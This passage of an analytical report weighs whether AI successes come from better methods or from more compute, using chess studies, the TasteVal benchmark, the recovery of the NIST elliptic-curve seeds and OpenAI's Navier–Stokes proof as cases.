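Monroe and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, in which they trained small networks of similar size on the same games and changed only how the networks represent distance on the board. Ruoss's networks treat the squares as one long line, so opposite corners count as far apart, although a bishop can cross between them in one move. The new design learns which squares are connected and adjusts this to the position. It gained 83 points over a simpler design and could match that design with about 60% of the computation. This gap comes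 from a better method, which describes the problem in a more suitable way.

Changing what we score can also change which curve is higher. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a network only on chess puzzles, it solved puzzles better than any of their other versions but lost about 260 points in games.

### Teaching grandmasters

If Deutsch's reply is right, people can learn any better methods that machines have in chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They looked in AlphaZero for knowledge that people lack and for new ways of reasoning, both of which they distinguish from its raw computing power.

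Researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the line of play it chose from lines it had considered and rejected. They kept a pattern only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed about a quarter of the rest because human games seemed to contain those ideas already.

In one example, the natural move is to develop a bishop to a central square. AlphaZero, playing White, first uses the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king, then retreats it to that same square. A few moves later it gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade. White is better here because of the earlier pawn move, without which White would be lost.

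Each grandmaster tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They had no more time or computing power than before, so if the improvement is real, part of AlphaZero's advantage was a method that people could learn from 12 to 16 examples. This is the best evidence for Deutsch's reply.

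It is still weak evidence. No comparison group practised on other positions, the new puzzles may have been easier, and the grandmasters may only have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention most of these problems and call the study a proof of concept. They also picked ideas that were easy to teach, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Even after the lesson, some of the best players in the world missed more than half of the puzzles.

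Some of what the machines have learned may be hard to put in human terms. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could detect familiar ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a chess network, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers. The deeper layers may represent different ideas, or the same ideas in a form that the test couldn't detect.

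### Experiments on a fixed budget

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the distance between two curves directly. It used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. People and AI models designed the experiments and interpreted the results, and the same AI programmer ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

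A compute multiplier compares how much computing time the best expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison favored the experts in one way, because it set the average of the model's runs against the best of at least two human attempts at each problem. The 24 experts had relevant research experience, and each had up to 16 paid hours to read about the topic first.

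More computing for experiments can't explain the model's lead, because everyone had the same budget. But the budget didn't include the model's own thinking, which was limited only by the five-day deadline. An older model, Opus 5.0, did better the more it thought. When the researchers made it keep thinking between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval includes no change. Opus 5.0 was then statistically indistinguishable from the newer Opus 5.5, but cost 42% more. So the newer model seems to do somewhat better with the same amount of thinking, and extra thinking can make up much of the difference. We don't know how the experts would have done with as much thought per experiment as the model had.

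The experts also had to design experiments and interpret results without AI help, so TasteVal can't test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, which is about people who use AI. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

The model's advantage may not extend to messier research, where nobody supplies a quick and reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0 on four of the problems, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts hadn't faced that version, so this doesn't show that they would have won. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, people were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Another leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. None of the human or model solutions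 the researchers classified contained a truly new component.

TasteVal also doesn't directly test the question of this report, because each reasoner gathered its own evidence. Its results therefore depend partly on skill at choosing experiments, as well as on skill at drawing conclusions from given results. In a side study closer to our question, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier results from the same attempt, and asked them to predict each score. They estimated the irreducible error by running 24 of the experiments nine times each. On their scale, predicting that each score will equal the previous one gives an error of 0.61, and even perfect knowledge of the average result would leave an error of at least 0.21. The models closed about half of the gap between these two errors, so they had not yet got everything out of the evidence.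 Nobody gave people the same task, so we can't say whether models or people use the evidence better.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026, an AI solved a puzzle that people had tried and failed to solve, apparently using little computing. Much of the web relies on a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects used in encryption, that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda explains that someone made each curve by putting a starting number, or seed, through a scrambling function. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without an explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found curves it could break.

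The agency's Jerry Solinas had apparently made the seeds by scrambling a phrase. Schneier (2023) reports in *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds* that Solinas later tried to reconstruct them but had forgotten the phrase. Valsorda offered a reward, and people searched for the phrase.

*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's internal models found in under half an hour that the seeds came not from a phrase but from an ordinary random-number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock. Valsorda reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026).

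A rough calculation suggests why the right idea mattered more than computing power. Five words chosen from a list of 2,000 can form about 3 × 10¹⁶ phrases, before allowing for spelling and punctuation. If the clock counted whole seconds, a year gives only about 3 × 10⁷ starting points for each kind of generator, a billion times fewer. Even someone who was 95% sure that a phrase was used had good reason to try the clock first, because there was so much less to search. Searching in order of probability alone is a mistake of method that more computers would not have corrected.

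Method therefore explains this success better than resources do, but the comparison is confounded in several ways. The model may have known more than the searchers about the software of the 1990s. The searchers had a witness's misleading recollection, and the model may have given it less weight by luck. We also don't know how many other old puzzles Anthropic's models have failed to solve, or how many hours people spent on this one. As Deutsch would expect, the gap closed as soon as people heard the answer, and anyone can now check the clock.

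### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, looks at first like the opposite case. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. Live Science (September 2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer has checked the proof.

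That is 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. In Bostrom's terms it is a collective achievement, and the number of agents may explain much of it. Even if the agents had worked separately, each with only a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 96%.

But the number of agents can't be the whole explanation, because 10,000 copies of a weak program would have produced nothing. We also don't know that the agents used more effort than people had. Mathematicians have worked on these equations for generations, and their combined hours may well exceed 880,000. An hour of an agent's work also isn't equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's.

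The source of the method is also in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the approach after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says that what Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had a hint that other mathematicians lacked, and a good hint can help more than thousands of extra workers.

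In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force, as Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* They relied heavily on AI. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture, since two people using AI proved something that OpenAI's agents had not, but it doesn't show how much of the reasoning the two people did themselves.

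OpenAI would need more runs to separate method from resources. It could give the problem to 100 agents and to 1,000 agents of the newer model, and run an older model with the full 10,000 agents for the same 88 hours. If the older model succeeded too, the advantage over mathematicians would seem to come mainly from the number of agents. If it failed while a few hundred of the newer agents succeeded, the newer model would have the better method. All the models would have to come from before September 2026, because later ones may have been trained on the proof.
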